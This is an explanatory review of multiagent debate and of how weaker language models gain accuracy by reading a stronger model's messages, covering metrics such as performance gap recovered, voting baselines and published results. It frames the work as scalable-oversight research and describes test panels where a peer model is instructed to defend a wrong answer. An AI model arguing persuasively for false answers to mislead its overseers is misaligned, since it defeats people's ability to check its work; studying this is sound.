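# Transferring a stronger model's knowledge to weaker language models through messages

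## The question, the debate protocol and the measure of success

A language model is a program that produces text. Its abilities depend largely on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it, and models differ widely in how often they answer hard questions correctly. Developers can improve a weak model by training it further, which changes its weights. They can also let it read what a stronger model has written about a question, which often improves its answer without changing the weights. This takes little set-up and works even with models that outsiders can reach only by exchanging text.

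Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, give an example of such an exchange. Two models must find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model makes mistakes in the algebra, tries a few values and answers 225. The other counts 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets 595, the correct total. Each model then reads the other's working. The model that answered 225 now uses the correct number of rubies, but it still subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. After another reading, it answers 595 and writes that it agrees with the other solution.

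Both models in that example were copies of the same system, so neither was better at mathematics overall; one happened to be right. Suppose instead that the confused model is small and the other is much more capable. The small model will read correct working far more often than it could produce it, so its score should rise. How much does it rise? Does the small model follow the argument and repair its own mistake, as happened with the rubies, or does it just adopt the other model's answer, as may have happened at the end? When does reading the message leave it worse off?

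When two models answer the same questions on a task, the more accurate one is the strong model and the other is the weak model, so the same model can be strong at algebra and weak at chess. The capability gap is the strong model's accuracy minus the weak model's, in percentage points.

### Why it matters for oversight

This question is of interest partly because small models cost less to run, and partly because it bears on oversight, which means checking what an AI system does when it is more capable than whoever checks it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting pictures. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are beyond the person's own skill, but the person can still recognise a good performance. On harder tasks, the person cannot reliably judge the answer, because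 it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

In experiments on this problem, the weak model stands in for a person, or for an older and less capable system that people already trust. Weak models are fast and cheap to run, and researchers can choose questions with known answers to measure exactly how often the weak model ends up right. But Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from human supervisors, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states one such difference. The question had already been raised about people in MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps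 reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023). There, Anca Dragan of the University of California at Berkeley, who was not involved in the work by Du and colleagues, asked whether people could reach better answers by deliberating with a language model.

Researchers call the overseer's task elicitation, which means getting a model to put what it already knows or can do into a form that someone else can use. The term implies that the model has the knowledge, and Burns and colleagues make this explicit when they argue that a weak supervisor only has to draw out what a strong model knows, not teach it anything new. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) say they aim to let non-experts elicit the truth from experts. A capable model can also write a convincing defence of a wrong answer, which makes the overseer's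 task harder.

"Weak-to-strong" usually refers to weak-to-strong generalization, a method introduced by Burns and colleagues in which a weak model labels examples and a strong model trains on those labels, in the hope that it will outperform the weak model. Here, knowledge instead passes from the strong model to the weak one, which reads the strong model's messages, and neither model's weights change. The two lines of work share a motive and a measure of success.

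### The debate protocol, step by step

Most experiments on message exchange use some version of multiagent debate, a procedure that Du and colleagues first posted in 2023. An "agent" is one running copy of a model.

1. Each agent gets the question and answers it independently, with its reasoning written out.
2. A script copies the full responses of all the other agents into a new prompt for each agent. In one wording, the prompt asks for an updated response "using the opinion of other agents as additional advice".
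3. All agents revise at the same time. The script then passes the revised responses around again, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer becomes the answer of the panel.

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the middle steps. In the first round, an agent's output depends only on the question and its own instructions. In every later round, it also depends on all the responses from the round before.

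The procedure needs only the text that the models produce. The prompt does not label any solution as the better one, so a weak model has to work out from the text alone whom to believe. The agents may still disagree at the end, so a vote decides the final answer. Du and colleagues could lengthen or shorten the discussion by changing how strongly the prompt encouraged agents to rely on the other agents' opinions. When the panel was large, they sometimes replaced the full responses with a summary, which shortens the message but also changes its content.

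Cost determines the size of most panels. Du and colleagues mainly ran three agents for two rounds, counting the independent answers as round one, so each question took six model responses. Other teams count the independent answers as round zero. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, also use three agents but have them revise four times after the independent answers, for fifteen responses per question. "Two rounds" can therefore mean one revision or two, depending on the paper.

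Du and colleagues mostly used panels made up of copies of a single model. To study transfer, a researcher replaces one copy with a different model, called the peer, and observes how its messages affect the receivers, the models that read them and may revise their answers. Nilayam and colleagues used one peer and two receivers. Because two receivers can outvote the peer, the final vote is a poor measure of what the peer has passed on. Nilayam and colleagues therefore measured the receivers' own answers before and after they read the peer's.

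### Debate with a judge

The word "debate" already had a different meaning in AI safety. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents raise these points so that the judge doesn't have to think of them. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in a given setting.

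Judged debate differs from the multi-agent debate protocol of Du and colleagues in almost every respect that bears on transfer. Judged debaters try to win, so an agent that switches to a new proposal halfway through has conceded and should lose, whereas in multi-agent debate the researcher hopes that agents will change their answers. The weak party judges the discussion instead of joining it, and need not have produced an answer of its own. When the two debaters defend opposing answers, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, one of them argues for a false answer. In multi-agent debate, a receiver meets false arguments only when a peer got the question wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also distinguish debate before a judge from methods that combine round-robin discussion with majority voting.

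So results from one kind of debate are weak evidence about the other. A model might be good at correcting its own solution after seeing a better one and still be a poor judge between two skilled advocates. Both kinds of debate also differ from the setting where a weaker agent asks a stronger advisor for guidance while working through a long task.

### Performance gap recovered

A raw gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the strong model is. Ten points is most of a twelve-point gap but only a fifth of a fifty-point gap. Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR) to handle this problem in their training experiments. They measured a weak model, a strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and a strong model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling. PGR is the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that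 the strong model closes when trained on the weak model's labels.

The same fraction works for messages, with different entries:

PGR = (weak model after the exchange − weak model alone) ÷ (strong model alone − weak model alone)

The measure of success is now the weak model's score, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model answering by itself, without extra training. Khan and colleagues measured similar lower and upper limits for judged debate. Their naive judge sees only the question and the candidate answers, their expert judge also reads the text the question is about, and the judge of a debate should score between the two.

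In a hypothetical example, a weak model answers 50% of the questions correctly and a strong model answers 80%, so the capability gap is 30 points. After debating with the strong model, the weak model gets 71%. It has gained 21 of the 30 points, so PGR is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. A PGR of 0 would mean that the weak model's overall accuracy had not changed, and a PGR of 1 that it had matched the strong model's solo score. PGR is negative if the weak model gets worse and above 1 if it exceeds the strong model's solo score.

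Now suppose that the weak model reaches 53% when it revises its answers without a stronger peer. Three of the 21 points then come from revision alone, and the exchange added the other 18, which is 0.60 of the gap. Nilayam and colleagues report this kind of corrected figure as "gap closed", and it is the better one to quote whenever the data allow it.

PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the models is small. If the strong model leads by only three points, one point of noise in the weak model's final score changes PGR by about 0.33. PGR also measures only the net change in right answers. On 100 questions, the weak model in the example could go from 50 right answers to 71 by correcting 21 mistakes and spoiling no right answers, or by correcting 30 and spoiling 9. Recovery is the rate at which wrong answers become right, and corruption is the rate at which right answers become wrong. Recovery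 is 42% and corruption zero in the first case, compared with 60% and 18% in the second. PGR is 0.70 in both cases, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about harm.

PGR's most serious weakness as a measure of oversight is that blind copying earns a perfect score. A weak model that always adopts the strong model's answer will get 80% of the questions right, for a PGR of 1, but will never catch a mistake. To show oversight, a high PGR has to come with evidence about what the weak model does when the strong one is wrong.

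### Three comparisons

It is easy to show that a weak model improved after exchanging messages with a strong one, but it takes three comparisons to show that the strong model's knowledge caused the improvement and that the exchange was worth the resources it used.

A weak model's score can change even when it revises alone, because models sometimes correct a mistake on a second look and sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. The "before" score is therefore the wrong baseline. The simplest control has one model reflect on its own previous answer. The same-model control is a closer match because it uses a panel made only of copies of the weak model, with the same number of agents, rounds and prompts as the mixed panel. The weak models then read other solutions in both conditions, and the main difference is which model wrote them. Nilayam and colleagues subtract the change in the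 same-model panel from the change in the mixed panel, which reduces the 21 points in the example to 18.

Another baseline is majority voting with the same amount of computation. A debate uses many model responses per question, and a researcher could instead generate that many independent attempts and take the most common answer. Voting often helps even without discussion, because wrong attempts tend to give different answers while right ones agree. Yang and colleagues match the number of responses, comparing two agents over eight rounds, four over four, or eight over two with sixteen independent attempts by one model. For a mixed panel, it also makes sense to take a vote over the first-round answers, including the strong model's, to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of adding a better voter. Matching the number of responses still favors debate slightly, because each revision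 requires reading the other agents' full responses and so takes more computation than a fresh attempt. Counting tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) gives a fairer comparison.

Papers most easily neglect to compare the debate with a direct call to the strong model. In the example, the weak model reaches 71% after the debate, but the strong model gets 80% by itself in one response. Anyone who can use the strong model and trusts it would do better to ask it directly. Nilayam and colleagues relate this to the distinction between transfer, in which the strong model already has the ability and the panel relays part of it, and composition, in which the panel combines partial knowledge into something no member had. A panel that beats its weak members has shown transfer at most. For its overall score to support a claim of composition, it would also have to beat the strong model,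 preferably when that model has the same budget for repeated attempts.

There are still reasons to use the weak model's answers, even at 71% accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues mention rate limits, cost and partial access to the stronger model. Another reason is oversight, since a direct call returns an answer that nobody has checked. The comparison is still useful in that case because it shows how much accuracy is lost by adding the check. In the example, an overseer who insists on the weak model's verdict gives up nine points of accuracy, and needs some reason to think that the weak model would have objected if the strong one had been wrong.

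## Debate among models of equal ability

A panel of copies of one model tends to outscore a single copy, even though all the copies have the same knowledge. Much of that gain comes from counting votes, which doesn't require the copies to exchange messages.

If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time. That rises to 73% with nine agents and 79% with fifteen.

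Majority voting only improves accuracy if the agents make different mistakes. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right, five copies will agree on the wrong answers too, and the panel stays at 60%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If five agents each have an independent 40% chance of getting a question with two possible answers right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. For questions with more than two possible answers, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough panel will almost always vote for the right answer if each agent is more likely to choose it than any single wrong one, even if each agent is right much less than half the time.

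### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues then ask what discussion adds to the vote. They represent an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. An agent with a 3 for the right answer and a 2 for the only wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from this distribution and then uses them to draw an answer. The first draw represents the model's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness in how language models produce text.

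An agent updates by adding 1 to the matching number for each agent's latest answer, including its own. Suppose all five agents in the illustration start with 3 and 2. If four answer correctly, everyone moves to 7 and 3, and their belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 70%. If only two do, everyone moves to 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 50%. On average three of the five answer correctly, which gives 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 60%.

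The general version is short. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer, *S* the sum of its numbers, *n* the number of answers it reads, and *m* the average belief of the agents who wrote them. After the exchange,

expected belief = (*S* × *p* + *n* × *m*) ÷ (*S* + *n*)

This is a weighted average of what the agent believed before and what the group believes. If both equal *p*, so does the expected belief. A sequence whose expected next value is always its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. A particular debate can still move toward or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

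The same model implies that exchanging messages can make the final vote slightly worse. The five agents err independently before the exchange, but afterwards they all hold the same updated belief, so any shift in the wrong direction affects all of them. In the illustration, a vote taken after one exchange is right about 67% of the time, compared with 68% for a vote taken beforehand.

### What a stronger peer would change

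One assumption of the proof is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess each add 1 to an answer's count. People who favour debate hope that correct reasoning is more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, but the update rule rules that out. The theorem therefore describes what to expect if models don't respond to good arguments, but it doesn't show whether real models do.

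The other assumption is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when all agents are identical and each reads all the others. It can fail even for identical agents if each reads only some of the others, as in a ring, because their beliefs then diverge.

The second assumption fails when one agent is stronger than the others. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and two are right 50% of the time, for an average of 60%. If they average their beliefs with equal weight, all three drift toward 60%. The weak agents gain 10 points each, for a PGR of 0.33, and the strong one loses 20. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a mixed group is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and the agents' numbers have the same sum. Any gain by the weak agents is then matched by a loss in the strong agent's accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a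 majority vote over the three first answers would be right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong agent alone.

To do better than this, the weak agents would have to give extra weight to right answers, and a stronger peer is one possible source of that bias. Choi and colleagues measured how much a perfect bias would help by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. With five rounds of debate, average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers. They also tried two practical substitutes. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These reached 75% and 76%, slightly below the 77% from a plain vote with no debate.

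### Voting against debate in experiments

Those figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Choi and colleagues ran it and Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, in panels of five agents on seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense. A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1%, the best version of debate averaged 73.8%, and a vote over the five first answers averaged 76.9%. For Llama the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote needed five responses per question, while the best debates needed fifteen.

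The averages overstate voting's advantage. With Qwen, voting scored 99% on arithmetic, compared with 76% for the best version of debate, and it also led on school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, that version of debate averaged about one point more than voting. With Llama, voting also led on those five, by about a point and a half. These results support the claim that debate adds little to voting, but they don't show that voting is better on every kind of question.

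They also fit the martingale only loosely. In most cases the agents' average accuracy changed little from round to round, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% in round one to 40% in round five. The published series starts after the first exchange, when Qwen's agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for a single agent working alone. So the first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy considerably. The theory doesn't predict this drop, though it describes the later rounds better.

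Scoring can also decide which method wins. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate beat voting by 75% to 67% when Choi and colleagues extracted final answers with Du and colleagues' method. Voting won by 94% to 89% when they required every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore reflect answers that a script failed to read.

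### Convergence on the majority

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model of belief. In this model, an agent infers which underlying "concept", such as the correct method or a common misconception, best explains the question and the messages it has read. For each message, the agent multiplies the weight of every concept by the probability that the concept would have produced that message.

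Each response multiplies the odds, so repetition has a large effect. If a response is twice as likely to come from a misconception as from the correct idea, five such responses shift the odds toward the misconception by a factor of 32. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, they outweigh both the dissenting responses and the question itself. With identical agents, the chance that another round changes the favoured concept approaches zero as the panel grows. They also show that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, and they doubt that adding models would help, because different models often learn from much the same data.

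One experiment tested the effect of repetition using sets of eleven responses, in which a chosen number gave a randomly selected target answer. The more often the target appeared, the more likely a model was to repeat it. Since the target was random, the models were responding at least partly to how often it appeared.

The two theories predict different effects on individual agents. Adding up answers does not change each agent's expected accuracy. If agents converge on the first majority, each of the five agents in the illustration rises from 60% to 68%, because each now gives the answer that a vote would have given. The panel is no more accurate than that vote. A receiver's score can therefore rise by eight percentage points in a group where no agent is stronger than the others, and the same-model control would subtract this gain.

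### Debate and sampling on the same budget

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with majority voting over the same number of responses, using 23 small open models from eleven developer families. In the main comparison, three copies of a model each answered a question and then revised their answer twice, producing nine responses. The control took a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

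| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate scored four points higher than a single agent, and voting scored slightly higher than debate. The difference between debate and voting was statistically significant only on common-sense questions, where voting did better. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens.

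Across agents and problems, debate changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%. Individual agents therefore improved on average, which is inconsistent with a strict martingale but consistent with convergence on the majority. However, voting did at least as well with the same number of responses. In a separate test with mixed teams, Ferreira and colleagues found that almost all the improvement from debate came from the first exchange. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2%, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

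Flaws in an experiment's setup can easily produce differences this small. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and for five models that reason at length, they exceeded the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Those models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points; afterwards the gap was less than a tenth of a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points because a cap on response length had cut off the independent attempts mid-argument. With the cap raised, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

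### New evidence or a shifted threshold

Discussion may change a panel's answers without teaching the agents anything about the question. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) separates two explanations for such changes. In "evidence expansion", a later message adds a fact or inference missing from the first round. In "recalibration", agents read the same evidence but become more or less willing to accept a claim. A stricter panel catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, so whether its score improves depends on which mistake it made more often before.

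Ji had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decide whether a given text supported a claim. One acted as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert, and each could revise its verdict after reading the others. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above to 4.4 points below that of a single agent. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel recognised 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single agent, and did about as well as the single agent on the unsupported ones. On another benchmark, the panel caught more unsupported claims but missed more supported ones.

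The single agent was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so the shift in threshold that looks like recalibration could come from the change of model and not from the debate. Ji says the comparison cannot isolate the effect of debate. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini, the gain of 8.5 points became a loss of 1.3.

Ji converted the panel's arguments into numerical vectors representing their meaning and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first round. The median distance was only 0.068, so most second-round arguments largely repeated the first round. That counts against evidence expansion, though a measure of overall similarity could miss a short correction that changes the answer, such as pointing out that a number applies to rubies and not to emeralds. However, on one benchmark, agents that could see the full history of earlier rounds scored 83.6%, compared with 78.8%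 when Ji hid it, so seeing the earlier arguments helped there even though every agent had the same evidence from the start.

Ji tried several versions of the prompts for the panel's three roles, and the panel got the same 49 of 120 test items wrong with all of them. Such persistent errors are a problem for both voting and debate, because both rely on at least some agents answering correctly.

### Small models that match a large one

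The best case for debate among roughly equal models comes from questions about culture. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) paired seven models, each with seven to nine billion weights, in all 21 combinations. The models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and decided whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable, or answered "neither" if the supplied rule of etiquette didn't apply. Each model gave an answer, commented on its partner's answer and then decided again. If the two still disagreed, a judge model read the exchange and chose the final answer.

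Alone, the small models scored between 63.5% and 70.7%. The best pairs reached 79.7%, slightly more than the 79.2% of Gemma-2-27B, a model about three times their size. But Gemma-2-27B was also the judge, so the pairs' score depended partly on the model they were being compared with.

Some debaters did nearly as well without the judge. SeaLLM-3 scored 68.1% alone and 69.3% after reflecting on its own answer, but 79.5% after debating with Exaone-3, the less accurate of the two at 63.5%. Copying from a more accurate model does not easily explain this 11-point gain, because the partner was weaker. Ki and colleagues suggest that models built by different developers on different data have complementary knowledge.

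Some evidence supports this. The most accurate model varied from country to country. On average, at least one member of a pair was right on 81.9% of the stories, so a pair that always settled on the correct answer when either member had it would score far higher than either model alone.

But different cultural knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The prompts gave every model the relevant rule of etiquette and described it as "always accurate", so the models didn't need to know much about the country. They often misjudged whether the rule applied. In one story set in Taiwan, the rule was about punctuality, but the character's possible offence was staying seated while her hosts stood to eat. Both models first answered "no", though one had noted that the rule was irrelevant. The other agreed with that point, and both changed to "neither", the correct answer. The useful message was about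 the instructions, and a second copy of the same model might have made the same point.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The pairs of Exaone-3 with Yi-1.5, InternLM-2.5 or Aya-23 had the most to gain from pooling, with at least one member right on about 91% of the stories, yet they finished no higher than pairs with less to pool. When Llama-3 debated with Aya-23, Aya-23 reached 77.5% accuracy, although at least one of the two had been right alone on only 72.9% of the stories. Some of Aya-23's correct answers must therefore have been ones that neither model gave by itself. This could be partly because the debate prompts asked for a short explanation, while the prompts for a single model asked only for the answer.

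Two controls would help settle this: pairs made of the same model, and a vote over repeated answers from both members of a mixed pair. The main comparison by Ki and colleagues has neither. Ferreira and colleagues ran the second kind of control on their own tasks, with 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, and a vote over the same number of responses from the same models averaged 89.4%. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after debating, which looks like the complementary knowledge that Ki and colleagues had in mind. But in those cases debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting by the same models gained 16.4, so the teams could benefit from complementary knowledge without exchanging messages.

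Teams of three strong models were an exception, scoring 0.4 points higher with debate than with voting. Another exception was on MMLU, where debate beat voting by 2.8 points in panels of five built from four different models, with the weakest entered twice. Discussion may be able to correct the extra weak member's answer, which voting would simply count.

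## Panels with one stronger member

Copies of one model have little new information to give each other, and their debates are rarely more accurate than a vote. If a more accurate model replaces one copy, the remaining copies receive solutions they could seldom have produced themselves. The martingale result then no longer applies to them, so they can gain accuracy just by giving the stronger model's answers some weight, and they gain more if they can identify which of those answers are right.

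Nilayam and colleagues measured this gain with panels designed to distinguish between transferring the peer's ability and composing a new one. If most of the gain comes from transfer, receivers should benefit only from a peer more accurate than they are, and the benefit should depend on how often they accept its correct answers. The panel's accuracy should also approach the peer's without exceeding it, and the benefit should disappear when the peer is told to argue for wrong answers.

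### Four matched panels

For each pairing of a receiver with a peer, Nilayam and colleagues gave the same problems to four panels of three agents:

- three copies of the receiver, as the same-model control
- three copies of the peer, whose independent answers show how accurate the peer is
- two receivers and an honest peer
- two receivers and the same peer with instructions to defend a wrong answer (its prompt contains both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one to argue for)

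The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between the peer-only panel and the receiver-only panel before any exchange. Subtracting the same-model control isolates the peer's effect:

gain = (change in the receivers' accuracy beside the peer) − (change in accuracy in the receiver-only panel)

Two copies of Llama-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, improved by about 26 points after one exchange with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. Three copies of Llama-70B by themselves lost about 2 points. Compared with that baseline, the gain from including GPT-OSS-120B is about 28 points.

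The main comparison covers nine pairings, six on MATH-hard (the 262 problems in the top two difficulty levels of a competition mathematics dataset) and three on GSM8K. The table gives the results of the first exchange, when the receivers have read only the peer's independent answer. Reception is the probability that a receiver whose initial answer was wrong changes to the right answer, given that the peer's initial answer was right.

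| Receiver | Peer | Problems | Gap (points) | Reception | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH-hard | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH-hard | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash | MATH-hard | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
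| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

The six receivers with a stronger peer gained 9.6 points on average, while the three with a weaker peer gained half a point. Almost all of the gain came from repairing mistakes. Compared with the receiver-only panels, an honest peer raised recovery by 20 points on average and left corruption about the same. The receivers also corrected themselves far less often when the peer was wrong too. Llama-70B did so in 10% of those cases, compared with 71% when the peer was right.

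Two pairs of models were tested in both directions, which helps to rule out diversity as the explanation. Llama-8B gained 3.6 points from reading Qwen-7B, but Qwen-7B gained only 0.6 from reading Llama-8B. GPT-4.1 gained 4.8 points from Gemini Flash, which gained nothing measurable from GPT-4.1. The difference between two models is the same whichever one receives the messages, so if difference alone produced the gain, both should have benefited. This pattern doesn't fit the cultural stories experiment by Ki and colleagues, where SeaLLM-3 gained eleven points from a less accurate partner, but that experiment had no same-model control whose gain could be subtracted.

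### Gap times reception

Nilayam and colleagues summarise the results in one formula:

gain ≈ constant × positive capability gap × reception

The positive capability gap is the gap itself when the peer is stronger and zero when it is weaker. The gap limits what the peer can supply, and reception is the share that the receivers take up. The constant fitted to the nine pairings is 1.088. The published predictions also imply a small fixed term of about 0.6 points, so a receiver with an equally able peer would still gain slightly.

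Reception helps explain differences in gain that the gap alone does not. Llama-1B had the second-largest gap, 23.3 points, yet it gained less than half as much as Qwen-72B did from a gap of 14.7 points. Across the nine pairings, a straight line based on the gap alone accounts for 77.6% of the variation in gain, while the product of gap and reception accounts for 99.5%.

Such a close fit is unsurprising because the three quantities aren't independent. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a receiver solves 50, and its peer solves the same 50 and 30 more. The gap is 30 points, and those 30 problems are exactly the ones where the peer can help. If the receiver accepts the right answer on 60% of them, it gains 18 points, which is the gap times reception. This result follows from counting alone, since gain and reception both come from the same set of revised answers.

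The formula can be wrong only to the extent that real panels differ from this simple case. Receivers sometimes correct a mistake without help, change a right answer to a wrong one, or are right when the peer is wrong. Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B come close to the simple case, with only the peer right in 38% of cases and only the receiver right in 2%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash are further from it. Gemini alone was right in 9.2% of cases and GPT-4.1 alone in 6.5%, so the gap of 3.5 points greatly understates how often Gemini was right when GPT-4.1 was wrong. For this pair, the formula predicts a gain of 3.8 points, and the observed gain was 4.8. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's construction partly guarantees the fit, and say that the fit shouldn't be the only support for the argument.

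The contribution of reception also depends heavily on one pairing, Llama-1B with Gemma-2B, which answered only 100 problems, once each. The other pairings answered hundreds or thousands of problems three times. Without the Llama-1B and Gemma-2B pairing, the gap alone accounts for 99.3% of the variation and the product for 99.5%, so reception adds almost nothing. The other five receivers with a stronger peer all had reception between 63% and 83%, too narrow a range to show the effect of changing reception.

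### Predicting new pairings

Predicting results for panels that were not used to fit the formula is a better test of it. Nilayam and colleagues kept Qwen-7B as the receiver on MATH-hard and paired it with two different peers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B. They measured Qwen's reception with one peer and used it to predict the gain from the other.

With Gemma, reception was 62.16%. GPT-OSS-120B leads Qwen-7B by 21.50 points, so the prediction runs as follows:

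- gap times reception: 21.50 × 0.6216 = 13.36
- times the constant: 13.36 × 1.088 = 14.54
- plus the fixed term: 14.54 + 0.60 = 15.14 points

The observed gain was 16.92 points. In the other direction, reception measured with GPT-OSS-120B predicted a gain of 6.59 points from Gemma, and the observed gain was 7.89. Both predictions were somewhat low, but they are stronger evidence than the fit to the nine pairings because each used constants that were already fixed and a reception figure from a different panel, so the gain being predicted could not influence the prediction.

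| Qwen-7B on MATH-hard | With Gemma-3-12B | With GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 9.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Reception | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Recovery, first exchange | 25.3% | 42.9% |
| Corruption, first exchange | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Gain, first exchange | +7.9 points | +16.9 points |
| Gain, after four revisions | +11.1 points | +21.4 points |

These panels give good evidence that a more capable peer brings a larger gain to the same receiver on the same problems. They are weaker evidence on whether the formula needs reception. Qwen's reception was about the same with both peers, and close to that of most other receivers, so a formula without it could do just as well. A straight line fitted to the gaps and gains of the eight larger pairings, leaving out Llama-1B, predicts gains of about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 7.7 with Gemma. Both predictions are closer to the actual gains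 than the product formula's. If the line includes Llama-1B, its predictions fall to about 14 and 6, and the product formula is more accurate. The case for reception therefore depends on the same 100 problems.

Nilayam and colleagues also paired Qwen-7B with Qwen-72B, a larger model from the same family. The gap was 7.1 points, reception was 52.2% and the gain was 3.4 points. The product formula predicts a gain of 4.6 points and the line through the eight gaps predicts about 6.1. In this panel, by contrast, taking account of the lower reception brings the prediction closer to the measured gain. But the reception figure comes from the same answers as the gain, and its margin of error runs from 39% to 66%.

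Reception very likely matters to some degree, since a receiver that ignores every message can't benefit from them. It's unclear how much reception varies among reasonably capable models, and whether anyone can estimate it without first running the panel on questions with known answers. In the nine pairings, neither the size of the gap nor the receiver's room for improvement reliably predicted reception.

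How often a model accepts a peer's useful corrections can also vary with the task. Gemma-3-12B accepted only 15% of Qwen-7B's useful corrections on MATH-hard, but 62.5% on a set of factual questions.

### Why a receptive model may gain nothing

Those factual questions came from MuSiQue, a benchmark in which each answer requires chaining two to four facts. Nilayam and colleagues used 300 of them to test a weaker peer outside mathematics. The receiver, Gemma-3-12B, answered about 46% correctly by itself, and the peer, Qwen-7B, was 10.8 points less accurate.

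When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma switched to a correct answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 5% when both were wrong. But Gemma gained only 1.2 points from having Qwen in the panel, which is within the margin of error.

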